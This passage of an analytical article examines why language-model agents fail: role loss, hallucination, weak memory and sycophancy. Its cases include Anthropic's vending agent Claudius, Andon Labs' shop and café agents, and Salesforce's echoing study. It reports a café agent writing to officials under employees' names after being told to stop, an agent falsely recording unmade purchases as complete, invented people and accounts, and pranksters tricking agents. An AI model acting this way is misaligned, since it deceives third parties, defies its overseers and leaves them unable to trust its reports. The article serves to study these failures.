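# How Autonomous Agents Built on Language Models Fail: Roles, Wording, Knowledge, Intent and Cost

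## What a language-model agent is, and the 2023 list of its weaknesses

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, receives their results and repeats these steps until it reaches a goal or stops. The model takes in text and produces more, one fragment at a time, following patterns learned from a very large body of writing. On its own, the model can only write, so a chatbot can explain how to cancel a hotel room, but an agent with access to the booking system can cancel it.

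Companies use agents to write software, deal with customers and run experiments, and social scientists use them as stand-ins for people. In 2023, when most of these programs were a few months old, a group at Renmin University of China reviewed about 100 papers on them and ended by listing six weaknesses the field still had to fix. The revised version of the review is Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), *A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents*. Much of the later research on how agents fail is relevant to these six weaknesses.

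### How an agent works

The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The tools and the loop are part of the harness, the ordinary software around the model. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) writes this as Agent = Model + Harness, where the harness is all the code and configuration other than the model. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) takes an example from the documentation of Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, in which Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

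At each step the harness sends the model a prompt, which is all the text the model is given. The prompt usually opens with standing instructions, called the system prompt. In the harness that *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes, these cover the agent's identity, its rules of behaviour, notes from earlier sessions and directions for using each tool. A tool is an operation the harness can run for the model, such as a web search or a database update. To use one, the model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, and the harness carries it out.

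Suppose a customer asks a hotel chain's booking agent to cancel a room in Lisbon booked for next weekend. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the customer's message, the chain's rules (cancellation is free until 48 hours before arrival, and the customer must confirm any change) and a list of tools.

The model's first output is a tool call to look up this customer's bookings. The call is only text, so nothing happens until the harness detects its format and queries the database. The harness then adds the result to the record: one room in Lisbon, arriving Saturday, 120 euros.

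The harness calls the model a second time, with everything so far in the prompt. Today is Tuesday, so the free period still applies. The model writes to the customer with the booking details and asks them to confirm, and the customer agrees.

On the third call, the model produces another tool call, this time to cancel that booking. The harness runs it, and the database returns a confirmation and a refund.

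On the fourth call, the model writes a closing message to the customer with no tool call, and the harness ends the loop. The trajectory is the full record of the run, with every message, action and result in order.

The model could fail at even this small job in several ways. It could skip the confirmation, misapply the 48-hour rule, or pick the wrong room if the customer had two. It could also write "your room is cancelled" without producing the call that cancels it. The model generates both the message and the call as text, and the harness connects only the call to the database.

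Longer jobs bring in memory. A model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the harness has to store whatever the agent will need later. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a short-term store (the text now in the prompt), a working scratchpad and a long-term database. Prompts have a maximum length, and when the record grows too long, the harness in *Agents' Last Exam* compacts it before the next call. Details can go missing there. They can also go missing when the harness picks which old notes to bring back. Wang and colleagues condensed the usual method into a formula, which in plainer notation gives each stored memory a weighted total:

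$$\text{total}(m) = a \cdot \text{recency}(m) + b \cdot \text{relevance}(m, q) + c \cdot \text{importance}(m)$$

Here *m* is one stored memory and *q* is the current query. The designer sets the weights *a*, *b* and *c*, and the memory with the highest total goes into the prompt. A memory that scores low stays in the database, and the model acts without it.

This makes it hard to tell whether the model or the harness caused a failure. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the harness leaves all reasoning to the model and does not second-guess its output. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) also has the harness control when to check the work, how to recover from errors and when the run may stop. On the second view, if an agent cancels the wrong room, the cause may be a weak model or a harness that should have caught the mistake. Test scores normally measure the model and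 harness together, so a comparison of two "models" can partly be a comparison of two harnesses.

### Working for people and simulating them

The booking agent does a job for someone. Researchers also build agents to imitate people, and several entries on the 2023 list are hard to understand without knowing about that use.

An agent that simulates a person starts from a profile in its prompt. For RecAgent, a simulation of film viewers by some of the same researchers, the team wrote a few profiles by hand, with age, gender, personal traits and taste in films, and had ChatGPT generate more from them. Other researchers gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, the demographic backgrounds of real participants in the American National Election Studies and checked whether its answers resembled theirs. Such simulations appeal to researchers because experiments on real societies are expensive and sometimes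 unethical. To study how a harmful rumour spreads, for example, a researcher can release it among simulated people.

Success means different things for an agent that does a task and an agent that simulates a person. Wang and colleagues separate measures of task success, such as the share of jobs an agent completes, from measures of human similarity, such as how closely its dialogue resembles that of people. A booking agent should never forget a rule or lose its temper, but a simulated hotel guest that never does either is probably a bad simulation, because real guests misread rules and get angry.

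### The six weaknesses as they looked in 2023

The first weakness on the list is role-playing. Agents usually work in an assigned role, such as programmer or chemist. Wang and colleagues thought that models handled common roles such as film reviewer well, but expected trouble with roles that are new or seldom discussed on the web, because the training text has little about them. They also cited earlier work suggesting that models capture human psychology poorly and lack self-awareness in conversation. One remedy was to fine-tune the model, or train it further, on data collected from real people in the rare roles, but this might damage its performance in common ones. Another was to design better prompts and architectures for the role, but there are far too many possible prompts to search. They considered whether a model can portray a role at all, but not whether it keeps to the role through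 a long run.

Wang and colleagues next listed a weakness they called generalised human alignment. Developers train models to hold to one set of acceptable values, so that a model refuses, for instance, to plan a bombing. They considered this a handicap for simulation, because researchers often simulate a society to find its problems, and a society of uniformly decent people has few. They suggested that researchers may have to let a simulated person plan a bombing in order to learn how to prevent real ones. They proposed using suitable prompts to "realign" models to represent differing values, but left the design of those prompts to future work.

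Prompt robustness is how well a model copes with changes in the wording of its prompt. Earlier studies had found that small changes could alter a model's output substantially. Wang and colleagues expected the problem to be worse in agents, because an agent has a whole framework of prompts, for memory, planning and so on, and a change to one can affect the rest. A framework that suits one model may also fail with another. They proposed writing the prompts by hand through trial and error, or having a GPT model generate them. Both methods can find a wording that works, but they leave the model just as sensitive to wording, so they don't help much when the variation comes from what customers write.

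The fourth weakness on the survey's list is hallucination, in which an agent confidently produces false information. For example, an agent given overly simple instructions for writing code may hallucinate, producing misleading code and creating security risks. The survey's suggested remedy is to have people correct the agent as it works. This is reasonable when a programmer is already watching, but it defeats part of the purpose of an autonomous agent.

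The fifth problem, the knowledge boundary, arises only in simulation. A model has been trained on text containing far more than any one person knows. Suppose a researcher uses a model to simulate which films a group of viewers would choose. Real viewers choose before they have seen the films, but the model's training data may include the plots and reviews, which may affect its choices. Wang and colleagues concluded that simulations need some way to keep the model from using knowledge the simulated person lacks, but gave no concrete method.

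The last item on the list is efficiency. Models produce text piece by piece, which is slow, and an agent may need to call the model several times for a single action, such as to search its memory, to plan and then to act. The survey offered no remedy for this.

These six entries are the early judgement of well-read researchers. Nobody had tested a common set of agents for all six weaknesses, and several of the reasons given are arguments about what training on web text should produce. Still, *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), a broader review, also lists cost, role-playing and hallucination among the open problems of agents.

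### Two terms with two meanings

Readers who come to the list from current writing on AI are likely to misread two of its entries.

"Alignment" is more confusing, because Wang and colleagues use it differently from most writers. Their "generalised human alignment" concerns whether a simulator can represent people with different values, including bad ones. Most writers use "alignment" to describe an agent's own conduct. *Exploring Autonomous Agents through the Lens of Large Language Models* (2024) uses it to mean that an agent's decisions should fit human ethics and values, and in discussions of working agents it often means only that the agent does what its user intends. These senses can conflict. A simulator that portrays an arsonist planning a fire can succeed at generalised human alignment, but a working agent that helps a customer plan one is misaligned in the usual sense.

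The difference also exposes a gap in the list, because none of the six entries clearly covers an agent that cancels both of a customer's rooms when the customer meant one. That agent has not hallucinated, and it may have stayed in its role throughout. For agents with access to bank accounts and company databases, this may be the list's most serious omission.

"Knowledge boundary" also has two meanings. In the survey, it is the limit of what a simulated person knows, and the difficulty is keeping the model from using knowledge that person lacks. For example, a simulated viewer who hasn't seen a film should not pick it for its twist ending. Elsewhere, the term often means the limit of what the model itself knows, and the difficulty is getting the model to recognise when it doesn't know something. A model that describes the plot of a film that does not exist has failed to do this. Progress on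 one problem need not help with the other, because a model that reliably admits ignorance about invented films may still be unable to set aside what it knows about real ones.

### Agents in late 2026

Agents have improved a lot since the survey. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* that its systems could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, updated its measurements in November. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the update shows that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

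The week may be a 50% time horizon, METR's best-known measure, which Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, defines as the human completion time of software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. If so, about half the attempts at such tasks still fail. Many of the human times in the new set are also estimates. METR's agents did worse on tasks where nobody can check the answer automatically. When asked to design new evaluations for METR's own use, they produced none that its staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

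OpenAI's estimates of how often agents succeed at its own researchers' work are similarly uneven. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that among tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March. But estimates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

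A prospective user can learn little from an average over such different tasks about what will go wrong, or where. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers on agent testing and concluded that rising benchmark scores often obscure recurring failures. They also found that agents that do well on the parts of a task do not reliably do well on the whole. This is partly because errors compound over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes a five-step job 77% of the time and a fifty-step job 8% of the time. Real steps are not independent, since an agent may notice a mistake and repair it, or may base later steps on it. A success rate also doesn't show whether an agent that failed stopped at step three or carried on and reported success. Finding that out requires examining individual runs,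 including what the agent had in its prompt, what it did next, and how the evaluators decided that it had failed.

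## Shops run by AI agents: Claudius, Luna and Mona

For about a month in spring 2025, a language-model agent ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic set it up with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety. *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's account of the run, is detailed enough to follow individual mistakes. Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Anthropic attributes the first agent's bad deals mainly to the model's training as a helpful assistant, which led it to give customers what they asked for. That is plausible, but the agents also had poor tools and poor memories, and many of their customers were trying to trick them.

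### A month in the office

The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, which Anthropic nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic told it in the system prompt that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The prompt also set rough limits on order sizes and described Claudius as "a digital agent" that could pay people at Andon Labs by the hour for physical work.

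Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change prices at the checkout and message its customers, who were Anthropic employees, on Slack. It also had an email tool for contacting wholesalers, but Andon Labs played the wholesalers without telling it.

Claudius did parts of the job well. When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. It started a pre-order service at an employee's suggestion, and it refused requests for dangerous items.

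Claudius was much worse at making money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. For a time it told customers to send their payments to a Venmo account that it had made up.

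The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them at a loss. An employee had jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others began ordering them too, and Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost. Employees also talked it into handing out discount codes, and it gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. When one employee questioned a 25% discount for Anthropic staff, who made up "99%" of the customers, Claudius agreed that the employee had made an excellent point. It announced that it would stop issuing discount codes, but resumed within days.

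### The blue blazer

On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. During the night it wrote that it had visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*, to sign its original contract with Andon Labs in person. From then on Claudius wrote as if it were human.

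The next morning Claudius told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

The episode ended after Claudius noticed that it was 1 April. Its notes recorded a meeting, which never took place, at which security staff explained that someone had modified it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was human. Claudius gave this explanation to puzzled employees and went back to selling snacks.

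Anthropic does not know what triggered this or why it stopped, but it mentions that the set-up was partly deceptive, because the instructions described email when Claudius was actually using Slack. Claudius's notes may also have contributed, though nobody has tested this. An agent that rereads its own notes can mistake something it invented for a record of real events. An invented meeting that "explained" the confusion would then give it a reason to write as an AI again.

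The 2023 survey predicted that agents would struggle in roles that are rare in their training text. Shopkeeper is a common role, and the prompt explicitly stated that Claudius was digital, so Claudius failed at role adherence, which means keeping the assigned identity for the whole run. This happened once, in one shop, so measuring how often agents lose their roles requires controlled tests with many conversations.

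### New tools and a manager

Anthropic described a second phase in a December 2025 follow-up, also part of *Project Vend* (2025). The company had replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and had rewritten the instructions. Claudius now had software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for checking suppliers' prices, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. It could set reminders and collect payment before ordering. It still could not pay for anything itself, so a person had to approve each purchase.

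The business opened a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic also added two agents. One, Clothius, designed and ordered custom merchandise, and many of its products made a decent profit. The other, a "CEO" named Seymour Cash, was Claudius's manager.

Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius reported to it over Slack. In one message Cash congratulated Claudius on its revenue, banned prices with a margin below 50% and told it to "Build the empire." In the same message, Cash gave revenue for the quarter as $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and the remaining gap as $12,287.25, but the actual difference is $12,350.80.

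After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away fell by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Refunds and credits gave up all the revenue from a sale, while a discount gave up only part of it. Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of those it decided. Some of the approvals may have been right, since a customer whose order never arrives should get a refund, but Anthropic doesn't break them down. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money in spite of Cash, its CEO.

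Left alone at night, the two agents sometimes sent each other increasingly ecstatic messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic eventually stopped this with firmer prompts.

Anthropic says that requiring Claudius to follow procedures was one of the changes that helped most. In phase one, Claudius answered requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In phase two, its instructions required it to check both with its research tools first. Prices went up and waiting times got longer, but the quotes were realistic.

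A procedure of this kind works because it adds a supplier's price to the prompt before the model writes its answer. Without the check, the prompt contains an eager customer's request but no cost, and the model can easily offer a low price. The agent Cash added no such information. It ran on the same model as Claudius and often saw a request after Claudius had already sided with the customer.

A second reviewer is useful to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose Claudius backs 100 bad requests. If the manager wrongly approves a fifth of bad requests, and its mistakes are unrelated to Claudius's, about 20 get through. If it makes the same mistakes as Claudius, nearly all 100 do. Anthropic thinks Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots, and that Clothius did better partly because it had a separate job.

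But Anthropic never ran the shop with the procedures alone. It introduced the new models, better tools and new prompts over the same months, and acknowledges that it did not separate the phases cleanly. Its employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals.

Employees found other ways to test the shop. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash drafted terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound before another employee pointed out that US law has banned onion futures since 1958. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard at $10 an hour, well under California's minimum wage. During a vote on what to call the CEO agent, an employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for one name. Claudius ended up announcing that an employee called Mihir was the new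 chief executive.

Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try the agent. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, the reporters talked it into a kind of socialist revolution in which it gave away snacks and a PlayStation 5.

### A shop with employees

Andon Labs started a larger business in April 2026. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to open a shop there and make a profit. Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, set the prices, commissioned a mural and interviewed job applicants. SFist (2026) reported that Luna got the shop, Andon Market, ready for its opening day but failed to schedule anyone to work. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, published during the shop's first two weeks, reported that Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought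 unlikely.

Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, citing the German magazine *Spiegel*, reports that Luna's shop had about $62,000 of its budget left after about four months. The shop had taken about $25,000 from 800 products and spent about $26,000 on Anthropic's models, slightly more than its sales, not counting rent, stock or wages. Luna had planned to leave off price tags and have customers phone it to ask what things cost, but the staff ignored this and put prices on the goods. One book was on sale for $48, with a printed price of $25 on the label underneath.

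The shop made the news in August when Luna "fired" an employee. *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) recounts the events, drawing on an earlier *Business Insider* report. Luna had written an attendance policy months before. The employee was then late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training, but it had lost track of its policy and took no further action. Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for the rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended parting ways, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

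So the company both prompted the decision and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, one of its founders, said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026), which summarises a report in *Time*, says the employee handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's working memory. The rules seem to have remained in storage, since Luna found them when asked to look. A human manager who had written the policy would probably have remembered that it existed, even after forgetting the details, but an agent has no cue to look for it if the prompt doesn't mention it.

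### Eggs without a stove

The Stockholm café opened in mid-April 2026 with a budget of a little over $21,000. Its manager is Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, and human baristas make the coffee. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff on LinkedIn and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. (Luna, by contrast, had still not obtained permits for its awning and sign by September.)

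Mona managed supplies badly. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins for a café with a handful of employees. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it missed the ordering deadline and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's limited context window (the maximum length of its prompt), because old orders drop out of it.

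That could explain the bread and perhaps the gloves, but not the 120 eggs Mona ordered in the first week for a café that has no stove. According to an Andon Labs account quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), the staff pointed this out and Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, until they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas put Mona's stranger purchases on a shelf that customers could see and called it the "Hall of Shame".

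Mona also wrote to the alcohol licensing department under an Andon Labs employee's name, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. Andon Labs told it to stop, but it did the same under another colleague's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. The instruction may have dropped out of the prompt, or Mona may have applied it only to the first colleague or disregarded it. These problems would need quite different fixes, and the trajectory might contain evidence of which one occurred.

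By May the café had sold about $5,700 worth of food and drink and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, though Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* notes that much of the money had gone on one-time set-up costs. Sales did not rise enough afterwards to make the café profitable. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that most days brought fewer than ten purchases. On many days Mona's token costs, the fees for the text the model reads and writes, matched or exceeded the day's revenue. With so few sales, even a modest bill would match or exceed revenue, so the comparison reflects the lack of customers as well as the price of running an agent.

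### Is helpfulness to blame?

Anthropic suggested in its first account that training Claude as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to agree to requests. In its second account, Anthropic suspected that this training had caused many of the problems by leading the models to make business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice."

The best evidence for this is that Claudius's errors mostly favoured the customer. An agent that is merely bad at arithmetic should overcharge people about as often as it undercharges them. The company that owned the shop seldom joined the conversations with customers, so an assistant that tries to satisfy whoever is writing to it will tend to give away the company's money.

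Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found the same thing on a larger scale, across seven vending machines at AI and related companies, with six models and more than 500 users. It describes all the agents as "very sycophantic", meaning that they flattered and gave in to users. None made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from staff. Some gave discounts after being explicitly told not to, so a missing instruction is unlikely to explain those discounts.

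In one case an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 offered a customer $50 of store credit for $1. Another customer asked for a thousand of these, and the agent agreed to sell him $50,000 of credit for $1,000. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying. During the same promotion it agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. When someone later asked whether the promotion was financially viable, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and then cancelled the orders. Andon Labs also found that reminding an agent of its profit goal helped it stick to that goal, which suggests that prompts can weaken the strong tendency to please.

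Models from OpenAI also made things up for the people they dealt with. An agent running on GPT-5 described a nonexistent tool for filling Amazon shopping carts, and when an employee doubted that it existed, the agent gave the tool's name and a list of its inputs. Another agent invented a four-person pricing team. Andon Labs interprets nearly all such cases as attempts to please a customer. They could equally be ordinary hallucination, since a model asked for names will often make some up whether or not it has been trained to be agreeable.

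Helpfulness can't account for other mistakes. An agent eager to please would have bought Irn-Bru for the customer who offered $100 for it. Selling a $25 book for $48 doesn't please anyone either, nor do missing sandwiches.

Missing tools explain some of the losses more directly. Claudius sold cubes below cost when it couldn't reliably see what it had paid for them, and Anthropic fixed this by adding a display of the cost. Andon Labs describes a clearer case. Its harness gave agents only the display names of Slack users, so pranksters copied an employee's profile and convinced an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went through, because a person had to approve the purchase. A less agreeable model might have questioned the price, but it could not have told the two accounts apart.

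Weak memory accounts for much of what went wrong in 2026, including Luna's attendance policy and probably Mona's repeat orders. An experiment that Andon Labs ran with about 25 journalists at *Fortune* distinguishes memory failures from gullibility more clearly than the shops do. Its agent, Vendo, had to buy supplies for a conference while the journalists tried to make it fail. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Vendo refused to buy firearms and marijuana, and that a forged letter on hotel stationery did not change its answer. But when dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had never made as complete. It ordered everything the night before the conference.

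Andon Labs counted several attempts a day by customers to fool the agents at every vending site. This is a much harsher test than an ordinary office would provide, and it probably inflated the losses from discounts and free goods. But trickery doesn't explain all the failures, because ordinary shopping exposed many faults in San Francisco and Stockholm. Helpfulness is still part of the explanation too, since the tricks worked largely because the agent was inclined to agree.

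Helpfulness training therefore seems to be a cause of the bad deals in the vending business but a poor explanation for the later ordering and staffing errors. Even its role in the bad deals is an inference, because every model in these shops had been trained as an assistant and there was no model without that training to compare them with. A proper test would put two versions of the same model, one of them trained to run a business, in the same shop with the same tools and customers. Anthropic has suggested such training but had not done it by the second phase.

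### One shop at a time

A single deployment is a good way to find failures that nobody had thought to test for, such as the duplicate Slack names or an agent announcing a new chief executive during a naming contest. One occurrence is enough to show that a failure can happen with a real model in a real business.

These shops can't establish how often agents fail, and they provide little evidence about which model is better. Luna runs on Claude and Mona on Gemini, but they also have different budgets and are in different trades on different continents. Profit is a particularly blunt measure because most of what determines it has little to do with the agent. A café that gets fewer than ten orders a day would probably lose money under a human manager too. According to PYMNTS, Andon Labs describes the café as a controlled environment for finding failures. It is controlled in the sense that people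 are watching and the workers' pay is safe, but the company has no human-run café to compare it with.

Human help also makes the results harder to interpret. Petersson told *Fortune* that these businesses have no human decision-makers, but his staff prompted the dismissal in San Francisco, and the baristas and shop assistants quietly correct many of the agents' mistakes. These people may be partly responsible for the shops' successes.

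Most of the accounts also come from companies with an interest in the result. Anthropic sells the model, and Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for Andon Market other than marketing for Andon Labs. That judgment is a little harsh, given how much embarrassing detail both companies have published. But embarrassing details get a shop into the news, and readers of the coverage will hear about the eggs and very little about the weeks of correct deliveries. Petersson told Lichtenberg, without offering figures, that after a year the vending business was running so well that he doubted humans could do much better.

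Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* does allow comparisons. Each model runs the same simulated vending business for a year, and its score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads with $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and the older Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. The two Claude models differ by about $245, but the stated margin on each score is over $1,000, so five runs are too few to rank them. A single run of one shop gives no way to estimate a margin.

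A simulated business has no baristas to message and no licensing office, so a good score in simulation may not carry over to a real business. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* is an attempt at repeated trials in the real world. AI systems come up with their own businesses, open them online and compete for profit. One business, Santa Picked Up, has made four sales and lost $177, and another, Same Day Funeral Programs, has made two sales and lost $503.

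## Two agents in conversation: how assigned roles are lost

Salesforce, a business software company, ran more than 2,500 conversations between pairs of agents and counted cases of a failure related to Claudius's claim to be human. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that set out to buy something and began to talk like the seller. It defines echoing as when an agent abandons its assigned identity and adopts its partner's language, perspective or aims.

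Companies want agents to bargain with each other on behalf of customers and firms. Researchers also use pairs of agents to produce artificial conversations for training and testing. These conversations are of little use if the simulated customer stops behaving like a customer.

### A customer that welcomes the guest

In the hotel version of the experiment, the customer agent had to find a room with a king-size bed and Wi-Fi for at most $150 a night. It gained a point for every dollar below that limit and lost one for every dollar above. The hotel's agent gained points for profit and for completing a booking. Each agent had private instructions and tools, and they shared only their messages. Other versions covered car sales and industrial supplies.

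Salesforce built 22 customer agents from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta models, and some agents used the same model at different reasoning settings. It paired each with three sellers, making 66 pairings, and ran each set-up at least ten times.

In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro played the customer and GPT-5 the hotel. The hotel offered a king room with breakfast and late checkout for $145, or $140 if the customer confirmed immediately. The customer accepted $140 and gave its name as John Smith. The hotel confirmed the reservation and listed the details. The customer then told "Mr. Smith" that his reservation was confirmed, repeated the price and the extras, and added, "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!" It then asked whether it could help with anything else.

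This did no harm, because the hotel had already made the booking and only the hotel's agent had a tool for doing so. In a car sale, echoing may even have helped the buyer. The dealer asked $35,500 for a Toyota, plus $500 for a backup camera. The buyer's agent replied as if it were the dealer, saying it could include the camera and keep the total at $35,000, and the dealer agreed. In a third case, which looks more dangerous, an agent sent to buy battery cells wrote a formal offer to sell 100,000 of them at $3.20 each. Shekkizhar and colleagues argue that echoing leads to worse deals, but they don't compare the prices agents got with and without it, so the size of the loss is unknown.

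They looked for echoing only in the 93% of conversations that ended in a completed deal, so a test that checks only whether the agent booked a room would have passed every conversation they examined.

### Which models echoed

Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst, echoing in 64% to 73% of conversations depending on the type of purchase. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales, 25% of hotel bookings and 17% of supply orders. GPT-4.1 stayed between 5% and 13%, and GPT-5 between 2% and 10%. Larger models did not reliably do better. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B averaged 11.5%, well below several much larger models. But a low rate in one setting is weak evidence about another, since the same Llama model echoed in 30% of a separate set of doctor-patient conversations, where most models never echoed.

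Letting models reason before replying lowered the rate only slightly, from 37.7% to about 33%, whether the reasoning effort was low, medium or high. The written reasoning seldom mentioned the agent's role. One customer agent referred to its partner as "the user", the usual term for the person an assistant serves.

Salesforce also tried three strengths of role prompt. The strongest told the customer agent that it represented only the customer's interests and had no responsibility for the hotel's revenue. Gemini 2.5 Flash's failure rate stayed above 60% with all three prompts, and the OpenAI models gave mixed results. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that the cause lies deeper than the prompt.

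That is probably right, but the hotel prompts were a poor test of it. All three versions of the customer agent's prompt included the line "You have flexibility in pricing and room assignments", which describes the hotel's job. They also used the name "customer agent", which is close to "customer service agent". A clearer prompt might well have produced less echoing.

### How people and models score a lost role

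GPT-4o graded the conversations. As a check, AI researchers read 150 of them without seeing its grades and agreed with it 91% of the time. By their standard, about 13% of the conversations GPT-4o flagged were false alarms. That hardly affects a rate of 70% but could matter a good deal for a rate of 5%.

The choice of judge matters more. On one shared sample, GPT-4o found echoing in 28% of conversations and GPT-4.1 in 46%, and two other judges fell in between. Shekkizhar and colleagues infer that their published rates may be too low. But their human reviewers found more false alarms than missed cases in GPT-4o's verdicts, so a judge that flags more conversations may be wrong more often. The large differences between models are more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

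Some cases are ambiguous. One customer agent wrote, "I've saved that offer for you", which Shekkizhar and colleagues count as hotel language. But the customer agents had a tool for saving offers and were booking for a human client, so the agent may have meant the message for its client and sent it to the wrong party. That would be a different mistake from losing its role, and it would need a different fix.

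Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, had two trained people label 200 artificial conversations for echoing. They agreed on 92%, but much of that agreement could have come from chance because most conversations contained no echoing. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is good for a judgement about tone and perspective, but people still disagree about some cases.

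### Does the prompt lose its grip?

Agents may lose their roles because the role prompt has less influence as the conversation grows. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of Meta's LLaMA 2 70B talk to each other under different instructions, such as always replying in French or always being joyful. To test an agent at a given round, they replaced its partner's message with a test question. A short program then scored the answer, for instance by estimating the probability that it was in French. This method avoids the problems with judges, but it only works for roles that a program can check.

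Over eight rounds, the agents followed their own instructions less and less. They also began to follow their partner's instructions, which looks like an early form of echoing. Researchers usually call this gradual loss of an assigned character "persona drift."

Li and colleagues suspected attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs all the earlier text when it produces the next fragment. The weights add up to 1. Let π be the share that falls on the system prompt. In a smaller LLaMA 2 model, π stayed almost level while the agent wrote a reply, then dropped between one turn and the next. Their remedy, split-softmax, replaces this share with a larger one:

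$$\pi' = \pi^{k}, \qquad 0 \le k \le 1$$

It then shrinks the other weights so that all the weights still total 1. If the prompt receives 10% of the attention and *k* is 0.5, its share rises to about 32%. This kept agents closer to their instructions, though stronger settings also lowered their scores on a general-knowledge test. Li and colleagues acknowledge that attention and obedience falling together does not prove that one causes the other.

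In Salesforce's conversations, echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, which seems to fit this account. But an agent can most easily start writing as if it were the hotel in confirmation messages, and those come near the end of a booking anyway.

Other evidence fits the idea of a fading prompt less well. *ContextEcho* (2026) compared a real programming session of 1,242 turns with filler text of the same length. After the real session, the model's answers were further from its usual assistant style at every point tested, by an average of 0.72 on a three-point scale. Length alone can't explain that gap. A fading prompt should also affect buyers and sellers about equally, yet in Salesforce's experiment the customers echoed more than the sellers in all three trades. Salesforce had picked strong models as sellers, but one of them, GPT-4o, echoed in 58% of car sales when it played the customer.

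### The pull of the assistant

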